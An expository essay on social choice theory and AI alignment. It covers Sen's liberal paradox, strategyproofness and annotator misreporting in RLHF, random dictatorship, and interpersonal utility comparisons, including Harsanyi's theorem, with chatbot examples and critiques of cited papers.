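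A reward model can respect every unanimous preference and still produce an inefficient chatbot, because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, good properties of a reward need not carry over to the policy trained on it. Suppose the original model gives Ann and Bob answer Z 90% of the time, and X and Y 5% of the time each. Both people prefer X and Y to Z, and the reward model scores X and Y 3 points higher than Z. If training multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of its reward, the chatbot still gives Z about 31% of the time. Ann and Bob would both be better off if it always gave X or Y.

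## Can an AI system respect both unanimous preferences and individual rights?

A rule can respect every unanimous preference and still let a majority decide what colour you paint your bedroom. Most people would say that choice should be yours. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) proved that even very weak protection for private choices conflicts with the Pareto principle.

Sen's theorem applies to rules that choose from a set of options. Under the Pareto principle, such a rule never chooses B if everyone prefers an available option A. *Minimal liberalism* requires that at least two people each get to decide between at least one pair of options. If Ann decides between A and B and prefers A, the rule can't choose B while A is available, whatever anyone else wants. The two options are supposed to differ only in something private, such as the colour of Ann's walls. Sen proved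 that no rule that works for every possible combination of people's preferences can satisfy both requirements.

### Two people and one book

In Sen's example, two people called Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would rather Prude had to read it.

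| Person | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

Prude decides between "Prude reads" and "nobody reads" and prefers "nobody reads", so the rule can't choose "Prude reads". Lewd decides between "Lewd reads" and "nobody reads" and prefers "Lewd reads", so the rule can't choose "nobody reads". Both people prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the Pareto principle rules out "Lewd reads", the only remaining option.

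The two pairs don't need to have an option in common. Suppose Ann decides between X and Y, and Bob decides between Z and W. From best to worst, Ann ranks the options W, X, Y, Z and Bob ranks them Y, Z, W, X. Ann's right rules out Y and Bob's rules out W. Both prefer W to X and Y to Z, so the Pareto principle rules out X and Z, and no option is left. Adding more people with either ranking doesn't change this result. If Ann and Bob both decide the same pair, their rights conflict whenever they disagree about it.

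Sen's proof uses only one profile at a time, so it doesn't need IIA, which links different profiles. Giving up IIA therefore doesn't avoid Sen's result, although it does let the Borda count satisfy Arrow's other conditions. Sen's proof doesn't need a transitive collective ranking either, only that the rule chooses something. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* calls Sen's result stronger than Arrow's because it has fewer conditions, but Sen's theorem also requires giving two people rights, which is much more demanding than having no dictator.

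### A chatbot's verdict on a political party

Mishra's paper applies the theorem to two annotators, A and B, and three statements a chatbot could make about a political party. Output 1 is that the party is fascist, output 2 is that it isn't, and output 3 is that its agenda is complicated and fits neither description. A strongly opposes the party but would rather stay neutral than reveal a political bias, so A ranks the outputs 3, 1, 2 from best to worst. B ranks them 2, 3, 1.

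Mishra says B should decide between outputs 2 and 3, which rules out 3. For the choice between 1 and 3, the paper names B as the person who should decide but gives a reason that concerns A. Both prefer 3 to 1, so 1 is ruled out whichever of them decides. That leaves 2, which satisfies the Pareto principle because it is B's favourite. The example as printed therefore contains no conflict between individual rights and the Pareto principle. To have the same preferences as Lewd, B would have to rank the outputs 1, 2, 3, which would be odd for someone who wants to say that the party isn't fascist.

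We can repair the example by keeping the rankings but letting A decide between 1 and 2, and B between 2 and 3. A's right then rules out 2, B's right rules out 3, and the Pareto principle rules out 1 because both prefer 3 to 1.

This is a valid instance of Sen's theorem, but it is hard to see why anyone should have these rights. If all users get the same statement, changing it changes what everyone reads, so no two outputs differ only in A's private affairs or only in B's. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) makes the same point about government surveillance. Sen's condition makes sense for the colour of someone's wallpaper, but for surveillance policy it would let at least two people each dictate part of the policy.

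Ordinary RLHF doesn't give annotators this power. In the idealised setting where it matches the Borda count, output 3 gets three points, output 2 gets two and output 1 gets one. Output 3, that the party is complicated, therefore ranks highest, which overrides B's right to decide between 2 and 3 in the repaired example. But output 3 is A's first choice and B's second, and B doesn't seem to have been wronged.

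### Does this make universal alignment impossible?

The theorem doesn't imply either of Mishra's conclusions, that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible and that any system built this way will be "misaligned with every user in some dimension". A rule that lets Ann decide everything obeys the Pareto principle and is never misaligned with Ann. The theorem also shows only that *some* profile of preferences produces a conflict, and the example printed in Mishra's paper doesn't produce one.

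The theorem shows that a system can't always both respect private preferences and obey the Pareto principle. It doesn't imply that a system must violate someone's private preferences. If each user chooses the tone of their own conversations, everyone gets the tone they want. Mishra's example of a private preference is a student who doesn't want to encounter racist language. The student can tell the chatbot this, and annotators can reward answers that respect such requests, so RLHF can train a model to treat users differently.

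A version of the problem does affect chatbots. Suppose Ann and Bob each have their own chatbot, which can come with or without a filter for conspiracy theories. Each wants an unfiltered chatbot but cares more about the other having a filtered one, because each thinks the other is gullible.

| Ann's chatbot | Bob's chatbot | Ann's ranking | Bob's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Filtered | 1st | 4th |
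| Filtered | Filtered | 2nd | 2nd |
| Unfiltered | Unfiltered | 3rd | 3rd |
| Filtered | Unfiltered | 4th | 1st |

If each person has the right to choose their own setting, those rights rule out every combination except two unfiltered chatbots. But both people would rather have two filtered ones. Here the options do differ in private matters, so we can't dismiss the conflict by saying that the rights make no sense.

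### Rights that people can trade

One reply is that Ann and Bob should make a deal in which each accepts a filter if the other does too. The philosopher Allan Gibbard built this idea into the definition of a right. Karni explains in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* that Gibbard's rights are alienable, meaning that their owners can give them up. Ann gives up a right when using it would lead to a result she likes less. If both chatbots are filtered and Ann removes her filter, Bob can then remove his, and Ann prefers two filtered chatbots to two unfiltered ones. She therefore waives her right to remove her filter first, and Bob waives his for the same reason. Filtering both chatbots is then permissible, and the conflict disappears.

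The deal is hard to enforce. Once Bob has a filter, Ann would prefer to remove hers, so someone has to make her keep it. In the book example, someone would have to check that Prude was really reading. A developer might also infer from people's rankings that they "would" waive their rights, and then impose the filters without asking, which is quite different from Ann and Bob making the deal themselves. With millions of users who all have opinions about each other's chatbots, it is also hard to imagine everyone agreeing to such a deal.

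### Rights as control over one's own actions

Other critics think Sen defined rights wrongly. Under his definition, a person's right restricts which outcomes society may choose, based on what that person prefers. The philosophers Robert Nozick and Peter Gärdenfors and the economist Robert Sugden instead treated rights as freedom to choose among certain actions. The outcome depends on everyone's actions, as in a game, and a right guarantees only that nobody stops you from choosing yours.

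The difference matters even when people choose clothes. In *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, Pattanaik and Xu (2006) note that Sen's idea would fit with letting people decide between *every* pair of outcomes that differ only in their own private affairs. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose a white or a blue shirt. Ann wants their shirts to match and Bob wants them to differ. Whatever they wear, one of them would rather have worn the other colour, so these stronger rights rule out all four combinations even without the Pareto principle. But if each person picks their own shirt, nobody's rights seem to have been violated, even if one person is disappointed. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) also use a counterexample to argue that Sen's concept often conflicts with our intuitive view of rights.

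Defining rights as actions removes the conflict between rights in the shirt example, but it doesn't make the outcome efficient. In the filter example, Ann and Bob are each better off with an unfiltered chatbot whatever the other does. Both therefore choose unfiltered chatbots and end up with their third choice instead of their second, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003) states that several natural variants of Sen's paradox arise when rights take this form, and that the main game-based accounts were meant to describe rights better, not to remove the paradox.

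Yoshihara (2005) reports that some games satisfy plausible liberal standards and also have efficient Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where nobody can gain by changing only their own action. For example, we could add "filter mine if the other person accepts a filter too" as a third setting on Ann's and Bob's menus. If both choose it, both get filters. Neither gains by switching to unfiltered, because the other person's filter would then come off. Each can still choose an unfiltered chatbot, whatever the other does. However, both choosing unfiltered is also an equilibrium, so this menu doesn't guarantee the efficient outcome.

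Sen replied, in a passage Gotoh and colleagues quote, that someone still has to decide which actions each person may take. Their example is a smoker and a non-smoker in a public space. We can describe a game in which the smoker may light up, or one in which the non-smoker may forbid it, but we can't choose between them using the idea of a game alone. We also have to consider what the smoke does to the non-smoker, which again means comparing outcomes.

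### Discounting preferences about other people's affairs

The conflict over filters arises because Ann and Bob care about each other's settings. Sen's solution lets people have such preferences but doesn't always count them. A "liberal individual" asks society to count only those of her preferences that fit with what other people want in their own protected spheres. Ann wants to remove her own filter and knows that Bob wants to remove his. Her preference for two filtered chatbots over two unfiltered ones doesn't fit with those two wishes taken together, so she doesn't ask for it to count. The preference that caused the conflict is then no longer counted as unanimous, and both chatbots can be unfiltered, even if Ann is the only liberal individual.

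The outcome is still inefficient, because Ann and Bob would both prefer two filters. The rule disregards that preference because it treats their reasons as illegitimate. I think many liberals would accept this inefficiency, at least where people are simply being nosy.

With a chatbot, though, the reasons behind a preference are hard to identify, because a comparison between two answers doesn't show whether an annotator was thinking of their own conversations or other people's. Some preferences about other people's conversations should also count. A parent may want a filter on a child's chatbot, and everyone has an interest in whether a stranger's chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent.

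Another option is to narrow the rights. Saari and Petron (2019) suggest letting people decide between two options only if their decision doesn't impose "strong negative externalities" on others. In the book example, each person's decision moves the other from their first choice to their last, so both decisions seem to impose strong externalities. But this approach lets people limit your freedom by objecting strongly to what you do.

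*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a Pareto condition and individual rights are compatible if people decide only between options that leave everyone else's utility unchanged. When outcomes are certain, the basic reason is that using such a right makes one person better off and nobody worse off, so a series of such moves can never lead back to where it started. But the right no longer applies if even one user is bothered by what another user's chatbot says.

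### Rights where society disagrees

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, accept that society can't rank every option, but argue that an AI system can still follow the rankings on which people generally agree. They call a system socially aligned if it never contradicts those rankings. They see rights as a common way to express this partial agreement while leaving room for other choices. Where people disagree, society may still agree that AI systems and their operators should be free to choose. Otherwise, settling the conflict is up to governance.

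In the student essay *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, aashishreddy reads this as a proposal to fall back on rights when social preferences give no clear guidance, and objects that Sen's theorem rules this out. The objection is right about the simplest version, in which a system follows unanimous preferences on any pair where they exist and rights on the other pairs. Ann and Bob disagree about every pair that their rights cover, so the rights apply in full, and the system again has to reject all four combinations.

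Setting an order of priority avoids the deadlock, but the order matters:

- If the system applies rights first, it gives both people unfiltered chatbots, which is inefficient.
- If it first removes every inefficient option, two unfiltered chatbots are no longer available. Applying the rights to what remains then rules out two filtered chatbots, so one person gets a filter and the other doesn't. This is efficient, but it gives one person their last choice on a matter that was supposed to be theirs to decide.

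Korinek and Balwit's actual proposal is closer to a constitution, in which people agree on the rights. *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) finds that such rights can also conflict with Pareto efficiency. Everyone might agree to protect a choice and later, in a particular case, prefer that someone had chosen differently. But if the constitution's writers choose well which actions to protect, such cases should be rare and the losses small. The same seems plausible for chatbots, since most people probably care more about their own conversations than about a stranger's.

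A separate weakness of their proposal is that it also counts "near-universal agreement". Near-unanimous preferences can form a cycle, unlike unanimous ones. If ten equally large groups rank ten options in the same circular order, each starting from a different option, 90% of people prefer each option to the next one around the circle, so no choice respects all of these preferences.

### Letting users control their own conversations

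User settings put much of this into practice. In the party example, A's chatbot could give output 3 and B's could give output 2. Both would get their first choice, as long as neither cares what the other reads.

Gârbacea proposes limits on what users may set. They may choose style, tone and length, but personalization on value-laden topics needs transparency, user control and safeguards against reinforcing harmful biases. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm to users or third parties should be the same for everyone. The party example doesn't fit neatly into one category, because whether a party is fascist is partly a question of fact and partly one of how to use the word.

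Who chooses also matters. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) notes that a chatbot can adopt its user's opinions without anyone intending it, for example through memory of past conversations or through RLHF. A user who gets agreeable answers this way hasn't exercised a right to them. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) recommends letting users inspect, correct, delete or limit the stored information that shapes a system's behaviour, with stronger consent requirements for political and religious inferences.

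Settings work best for truly private matters, and someone has to decide which matters those are. The economist M. J. Farrell argued that when two states differ only in one person's private affairs, the choice between them belongs to that person and not to society. But Farrell expected the boundary between private and public to remain a major political issue. For example, what a chatbot tells B about a political party may affect B's vote, which affects A. Gotoh and colleagues therefore treat the assignment of rights as a social choice, in which people rank the procedures for reaching outcomes as well as the outcomes themselves. They identify conditions under which a rule can make that choice while obeying the Pareto principle, having no dictator and leaving purely personal matters to each individual.

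## Can a rule be efficient if people may misreport their values?

The rules discussed so far treat people's reported preferences as their real ones. But people who know how a rule works may do better by lying, and a rule that is efficient for the reported preferences can then be inefficient for the real ones.

Suppose Ann ranks four answers X, Y, Z, W, Bob ranks them Y, X, Z, W, and they use the Borda count with a coin toss to break ties. If both are honest, X and Y tie. Either person can then make their own favourite win outright by ranking the other's favourite last. If both do this, Z wins, although both prefer X and Y to Z.

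| Ballots | X | Y | Z | W | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | X or Y |
| Bob reports Y, Z, W, X | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Y |
| Ann also reports X, Z, W, Y | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | Z |

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if no one can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose a rule always picks exactly one option without using chance, works for every preference profile, and has at least three options that can win. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that such a rule is strategyproof only if it has a dictator, whose favourite among the options that can win always wins.

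The proof is short for two people and three answers if we also assume that the rule is efficient. Suppose Ann reports the ranking X, Y, Z and Bob reports Y, X, Z. Efficiency excludes Z, so the rule picks X or Y. Say it picks X.

If Bob instead reports Y, Z, X, efficiency still excludes Z. The rule can't pick Y either, because then Bob would gain by making this report when his real ranking is Y, X, Z. So it must pick X. It must also pick X if Ann swaps Y and Z, or she would gain by swapping them back. In both cases Bob gets his last choice, so he would gain from any report that changed the result. No such report can exist, so Ann gets X whenever she ranks it first.

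Bob can't have the same power over Y or Z, because Ann might rank X first. The argument works for any two answers, so if Ann's favourite is Y and Bob's is Z, either Ann has power over Y or Bob has power over Z. Bob can't have power over Z, so Ann has power over Y. The same reasoning gives her power over Z, which makes her a dictator. With only two answers, this last step fails, and majority rule is strategyproof.

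The theorem also doesn't apply to median voting on single-peaked preferences, because it assumes that people may have any preferences. Asking people for scores instead of rankings doesn't avoid the theorem, because Gibbard's proof covers any procedure that doesn't use chance, whatever people submit.

### Drawing a ballot at random

Random dictatorship draws one person at random and picks that person's favourite option. You gain nothing by lying, because your ballot matters only if you are drawn, and then an honest ballot gets you your favourite.

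Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) showed that every strategyproof rule that uses chance is a random mixture of rules that only one person can affect and rules that choose between two fixed options. If the rule must always pick an efficient option, it has to be a random mixture of dictatorships. If the lottery itself must be efficient ex ante, when people judge it by expected utility, the rule has to be an ordinary dictatorship.

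The last two requirements differ when there is a good compromise. Random dictatorship always picks someone's favourite, so the outcome is efficient. But everyone may prefer getting the compromise for certain to taking the random draw, as with answer 4 and the maximal lottery.

Gibbard's theorem assumes that nobody is indifferent between two options. If someone has several favourites, random dictatorship can draw a second person to choose among them, and so on. This keeps the rule strategyproof and its outcomes efficient. However, *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no version of random dictatorship for rankings with ties is both strategyproof and efficient in a stronger sense that compares whole lotteries.

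Even if people report numerical scores (cardinal utilities), random dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule that meets a weak unanimity condition. This is a theorem by Aanund Hylland, and *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2007) gives a new proof of it.

If 999 of 1,000 users want a chatbot to refuse requests for nerve agents and one wants it to help, the chatbot will help one time in 1,000 under random dictatorship. In *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, Lederer (2025) looks for rules that leave less to chance by requiring only that people with certain utility functions do best by reporting honestly. One such rule picks the option that a majority ranks first, if there is one, and otherwise picks at random from the options that at least one person ranks first.

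Suppose two people rank X first, two rank Y first, and Cara ranks Z first and Y second. If she is honest, each answer has a one-in-three chance of being chosen. If she pretends to prefer Y, it wins outright. Suppose she values Z, Y and X at 10, 4 and 0. She then expects about 4.7 from honesty and 4 from lying. If she values Y at 9 instead, she expects about 6.3 from honesty and 9 from lying.

The rule therefore works for people who like their favourite much more than anything else. Lederer also proves that if people may be almost indifferent between their top two options, no efficient rule of this kind can be much more decisive than random dictatorship. This is a problem for language models, because their two best answers are often nearly the same.

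### Impact vectors and menus

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* finds additional strategyproof rules by restricting people's preferences. As in linear social choice, each person values an answer by a weighted sum of its features. The model faces many queries, each with two possible answers, and gives each answer with some probability.

The paper summarises the model's behaviour in one *impact vector*. If the features are length and politeness, the vector's two entries are how much more length and politeness the model delivers, on average, than it would by tossing a coin on every query. A person's welfare is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by that person's weight for the feature. Two models with the same impact vector are therefore equally good for everyone, even if their parameters differ.

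The paper shows that a strategyproof rule amounts to offering each person a menu of impact vectors. Other people's reports determine your menu, and the rule gives you your favourite item on it. Lying can't change your menu, so it can't get you a better item. The proof for Ann and Bob used the same idea, since Bob's menu shrank to X alone.

One way to build such a rule is to hold a separate vote on every query. The rule uses only which answer each person prefers, and an extra vote for an answer never makes it less likely. Because a person's welfare is a sum over queries, an honest vote is best on each one. Majority voting qualifies, as does random dictatorship, which gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the votes. A single model can reproduce the average effect of random dictatorship, exactly or as closely as we like. Gibbard's theorem doesn't exclude majority voting here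 because the theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible ranking of the outcomes, including rankings in which a person's preference on one query depends on the answer to another.

The paper also concludes that RLHF is strategyproof if annotators always pick the answer they prefer. If they sometimes pick the other answer, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, they gain by exaggerating. For example, an annotator who would honestly pick one answer 70% of the time gains by picking it every time.

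This result differs from the Borda example, in which lying helped Bob, because the paper's model chooses between the same kinds of pairs that annotators compared, with the probabilities that the reward model predicts. If Bob lies about X and Z, the model becomes more likely to pick the one he likes less when it has to choose between them. But developers usually train a chatbot to produce answers with high rewards. If Z is unlikely to get the highest reward, Bob's lie does him almost no harm, and it can still lower the reward for X.

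The paper measured how much welfare random dictatorship loses on real preference data. Each loss in the table is a share of the largest total gain over coin tossing that any model could achieve. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a query. The last column shows how well the fitted preferences predicted choices that were not used to fit them.

| Decisions | Welfare loss | Majority margin | Choices predicted |
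|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| LLM responses | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The losses are smaller where people agree more. They are also far from the worst case, in which random dictatorship can lose almost everything because a few people care intensely and the majority barely cares. But the trolley figure relies on fitted preferences that predict choices only slightly better than chance. The totals also rest on the assumption that people who choose more consistently care more, which may be wrong.

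The data on LLM responses came from 2,387 annotators. Random dictatorship, ordinary RLHF and the policy with the highest total welfare each left some of them worse off than coin tossing did. Guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare prevented these harms but lowered average welfare. The study calculated how much welfare would be lost by ensuring honesty, but did not test whether anyone lies.

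### Unanimous but inefficient

The paper calls a rule *unanimous* if it picks the best policy whenever everyone has exactly the same preferences. Unanimity is much weaker than efficiency because it requires nothing when preferences differ even slightly.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara share a chatbot that can add warnings to its answers about gambling, alcohol and dieting. Each wants warnings on a different one of these subjects and mildly dislikes the other two warnings. On the subject where they want warnings, they gain 3 points if they get their way and lose 3 if they don't. On each of the other subjects, they gain or lose 1 point in the same way.

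A majority opposes each warning, so voting subject by subject produces no warnings. Each person loses 3 points on their own subject and gains 1 on each of the others, for a total of −1. If the chatbot gave all three warnings, each person would get 3 − 1 − 1 = +1. Majority voting is strategyproof and unanimous in the paper's sense, yet its outcome here is worse for everyone than giving all three warnings.

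Random dictatorship does slightly better. Ann gets 5 points if the lottery draws her and −3 if it draws someone else, so her expected score is −1/3. Each possible result is efficient because it is the dictator's favourite, but all three people would still prefer all the warnings to the lottery. They would even prefer tossing a coin on each subject, which has an expected score of zero.

Adding up the strengths of their preferences would solve the problem if everyone were honest, since each warning totals +1. But if Bob claims that gambling warnings bother him by 3 points instead of 1, their total becomes −1 and the warnings disappear, which leaves him 2 points better off. If all three people exaggerate like this and nobody can claim more than 3 points, the result matches majority voting.

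### The price of honesty in RLHF

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues show that similar lies work against existing RLHF methods for diverse preferences (*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). In their example, one annotator cares only about one feature of an answer, and a second annotator cares only about another. Answer A has 0.5 units of each feature, while answer B has 0.75 units of the first and none of the second. A has the higher total, so a method that maximises total welfare picks A, and the first annotator gets 0.5. If that annotator pretends to dislike the second feature, the method picks B and the annotator gets 0.75. They also show that the same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which protects whoever is worst off.

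In another example, one liar destroys almost all of the group's welfare by claiming to care intensely about a feature that nobody cares about. For this to work, the liar's claim has to match the combined strength of everyone else's preferences. With 1,001 annotators, the others' preferences would each have to be only a thousandth as strong as the maximum the method allows anyone to claim, so the example is less alarming for large groups.

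But preventing lies can also reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k annotators, a strategyproof method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible welfare. In the hardest cases, each annotator values a different favourite at 1, and almost nobody else values it, but all of them value the same compromise at nearly 1. The compromise gives an average welfare of almost 1, while random dictatorship gives about 1/k.

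Their proof for methods that use chance has a gap. It applies Gibbard's 1977 theorem, which requires honesty to be best for every set of utilities that fits a person's ranking, but the proof shows this for only one set. Hylland's theorem seems to fill the gap for methods that always choose an option if everyone ranks it first.

One proposed remedy is a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each annotator's weight for every feature, takes the median weight, and chooses a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. Someone whose weight is already above the median can't raise the median by exaggerating. The method also requires that the developer can adjust each feature independently of the others. Under that condition, the possible gain from lying shrinks as each annotator supplies more comparisons.

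Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that the policy approaches the best one as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow. This isn't true in general, because their proof assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight. If a third of annotators think like Ann, a third like Bob and a third like Cara, the median weight for each warning is −1 and the average is +1/3, no matter how many annotators there are. The method then gives no warnings, although everyone would prefer all three. The claim holds when preferences are spread symmetrically around the average.

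Even then, the guarantee needs a lot of data. One term in the error bound is proportional to k√(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per annotator. Ignoring constants, with 100 annotators and ten features, this term falls below 1 only after each annotator has made 100,000 comparisons. In the data on LLM responses above, annotators made about 57 comparisons each. In practice, the method's error may be smaller than the bound.

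### Would altruism help?

*The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (Savva, Lombardi and Jain, 2026) proves that altruists are in one sense harder to serve than selfish people, even though selfish people may lie to get their way. The paper studies *Berge equilibrium*, in which everyone else together does the best they can for each person, given the message that person sends.

A designer may want a procedure whose equilibrium outcomes are exactly the ones that a given rule selects, for every profile of strict preferences. If the rule is efficient, meaning that it never selects an option when everyone strictly prefers the same alternative to it, such a procedure exists only if the rule is dictatorial and gives one person control. However, if people are self-interested and the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, other efficient rules also work for groups of three or more.

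One such rule lets Ann name either Bob or Cara, who then chooses the outcome. Suppose Bob's favourite is X, Ann ranks the options X, Z, Y, and Cara ranks them Y, Z, X. The outcome can then be X or Y. In an altruistic equilibrium that produces Y, Ann gets her last choice even though the others are doing their best for her, so her message must force Y whatever they do. In an equilibrium that produces X, Cara's message must force X for the same reason. These two equilibria can't both exist, because Ann and Cara could send those messages at the same time and the outcome would have to be both X and Y.

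This kind of altruism is strategic and unusual. An ordinary altruistic annotator might answer honestly and let the developer weigh everyone's interests.

### Paid, anonymous and numerous annotators

The theorems show that people can sometimes gain by lying, but not that annotators actually lie. A paid annotator may not care how the chatbot turns out, and one person among thousands has little influence on it. Most bad labels probably come from haste or misunderstood instructions, which a strategyproof rule doesn't prevent.

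Misreporting by groups is more of a concern than misreporting by individuals. Suppose 30% of annotators rank three answers 1, 2, 3, another 45% rank them 2, 1, 3, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. For every 100 annotators, the Borda count gives 130 points to answer 1 and 120 to answer 2. Each supporter of answer 2 who pretends to rank answer 1 last takes one point away from answer 1. With 1,000 annotators, answer 1 leads by 100 points, so a single liar can't change the winner, but 101 can make answer 2 win. They don't need to coordinate if they all notice that answer 3 has no chance.

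Anonymity makes such lies harder to trace and could let one person submit many ballots. The risk of manipulation is probably low when a developer hires annotators to compare ordinary answers. It is probably much higher when the developer invites the public to vote on a chatbot's political principles, because organised groups then have a reason to take part. Choosing participants at random from the whole population would make it harder for a group to fill the vote with its own members, although the people chosen could still lie.

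## Does measuring how strongly people care remove the impossibility?

Arrow's theorem is about rules that use only rankings. In 1970 Sen proved that asking people for scores doesn't by itself remove the impossibility. A rule that meets Arrow's other conditions still has a dictator if it doesn't compare one person's scores with another's.

The reason is IIA, which here means that the collective ranking of A and B depends only on the scores people give to A and B. Suppose Ann gives A 9 points and B 2 points. The zero and unit of her scale are arbitrary, so we could rescale her scores to give A 1,000 points and B 999. Only her preference for A over B stays the same under every rescaling. Comparing gaps takes at least three scores, as d’Aspremont and Gevers point out in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977). If Ann gives C 0 points, the gap between A and B is seven-ninths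 of the gap between A and C on any scale, but under IIA the rule can't use C's score to rank A and B.

A rule that violates IIA can use the scores. For example, it could rescale each person's scores to run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, and then add them up. In the first example, Ann scored X, Y and Z at 10, 9 and 0, and Bob scored them at 1, 10 and 0. After rescaling, Y beats X by 1.9 to 1.1. But without Z, X and Y tie at 1, although nobody has changed their mind about either. The rescaling also assumes that the difference between best and worst matters equally to everyone, which is itself an interpersonal comparison.

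### Which comparisons are enough?

We might be able to compare people's *levels* (who is better off) or their *gains* (who benefits more from a change), and the two comparisons support different rules. Suppose answer X is worth 16 to Ann and 0 to Bob, while answer Y is worth 9 to Ann and 4 to Bob.

| Scores | X (Ann, Bob) | Y (Ann, Bob) | Higher total | Better for whoever is worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
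| Original | 16, 0 | 9, 4 | X | Y |
| Add 10 to all of Bob's | 16, 10 | 9, 14 | X | X |
| Take the square root of all scores | 4, 0 | 3, 2 | Y | Y |

If we can compare only gains, adding 10 to all of Bob's scores changes nothing meaningful. X still has the higher total, but the rule that helps whoever is worse off switches from Y to X, so it depends on information we don't have. If we can compare only levels, taking the square root of every score changes nothing meaningful, because it preserves who is better off than whom. The rule that helps whoever is worse off still picks Y, but the option with the higher total switches from X to Y, so now adding up scores depends on information we don't have.

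D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that these are essentially the only two choices. They assume IIA, equal treatment of everyone, and *strong Pareto*, which ranks one option above another if it is better for someone and worse for no one. If the rule can compare gains but not levels, it must add up utilities, as utilitarians recommend. If it can compare levels but not gains, then with two further conditions it must be *leximin*, which prefers the option whose worst-off person is better off, and breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off, and so on. The first condition is that the utility levels of people who are indifferent between all the options don't affect the ranking. The second is that the rule isn't the reverse of leximin, which favours the best-off.

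Both rules are extreme. Under leximin, a tiny loss to the worst-off person outweighs large gains to a million others. A utilitarian rule doesn't care how utility is distributed. Being able to compare both levels and gains doesn't produce much of a compromise. According to Blackorby and Bossert's survey *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2004), similar conditions then imply, for three or more people, that the rule either is leximin or follows the total whenever the totals differ. Compromises become possible if the size of each gain means something in itself, not just relative to other gains. One family of rules ranks options by

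$$-\sum_i e^{-\gamma u_i},$$

where uᵢ is person i's utility and γ sets how much priority the worse-off get. With the original scores, γ = 0.01 favours X and γ = 0.1 favours Y.

Interpersonal comparisons therefore remove Arrow's impossibility, but someone has to make them. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) reviews several ways to measure well-being. One counts the smallest changes in pleasure a person can notice, which implies that more sensitive people gain more from the same improvement. Another, from health economics, measures a large benefit to one person by how many people would have to receive a small benefit to match it, but this already assumes that adding up benefits is right. Comparable scores also don't solve the earlier problems of private choices and dishonest reports.

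### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi reached the sum of utilities by a different route in 1955, starting from choices under risk. His theorem has three assumptions:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- The collective ranking of lotteries also follows expected utility, with the same probabilities.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the collective ranking (*Pareto indifference*).

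It follows that the collective utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

$$W = a_1U_1 + a_2U_2 + \dots + a_nU_n + \text{constant}.$$

People who disagree about the probabilities, or about how much the future counts, create further problems.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an intuitive proof for two people, which we can put into symbols. Measure each person's utility from 0 for their worst result to 1 for their best. Let V(a, b) be the collective utility when Ann gets a and Bob gets b, and set V(0, 0) to 0. Now compare two tosses of a fair coin:

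| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Ann gets a, Bob gets b | Both get 0 |
| Second toss | Ann gets a, Bob gets 0 | Ann gets 0, Bob gets b |

Ann's expected utility is a/2 in both cases, and Bob's is b/2. Both people are indifferent between the two tosses, so the collective ranking must be too. It can't matter whether good luck comes to both people together or to one at a time. Taking expected collective utilities and multiplying by two gives

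$$V(a,b) = V(a,0) + V(0,b).$$

Ann is also indifferent between getting utility a for certain and getting utility 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise. If Bob gets 0 either way, he is indifferent too, so V(a, 0) = a × V(1, 0). By the same argument, V(0, b) = b × V(0, 1). The collective utility is therefore a × V(1, 0) + b × V(0, 1), which is a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities.

This proof assumes that any result for Ann can occur together with any result for Bob. Harsanyi's original proof also needed this kind of assumption but didn't state it. Later proofs avoid it by using linear algebra.

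### What the theorem leaves open

Pivato points out in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* that Pareto indifference does not restrict the sign of the weights. A system that always did what people liked least would satisfy it. Stronger conditions exclude such a system.

| Condition | Weights | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | Positive, negative or zero | Always doing what people like least |
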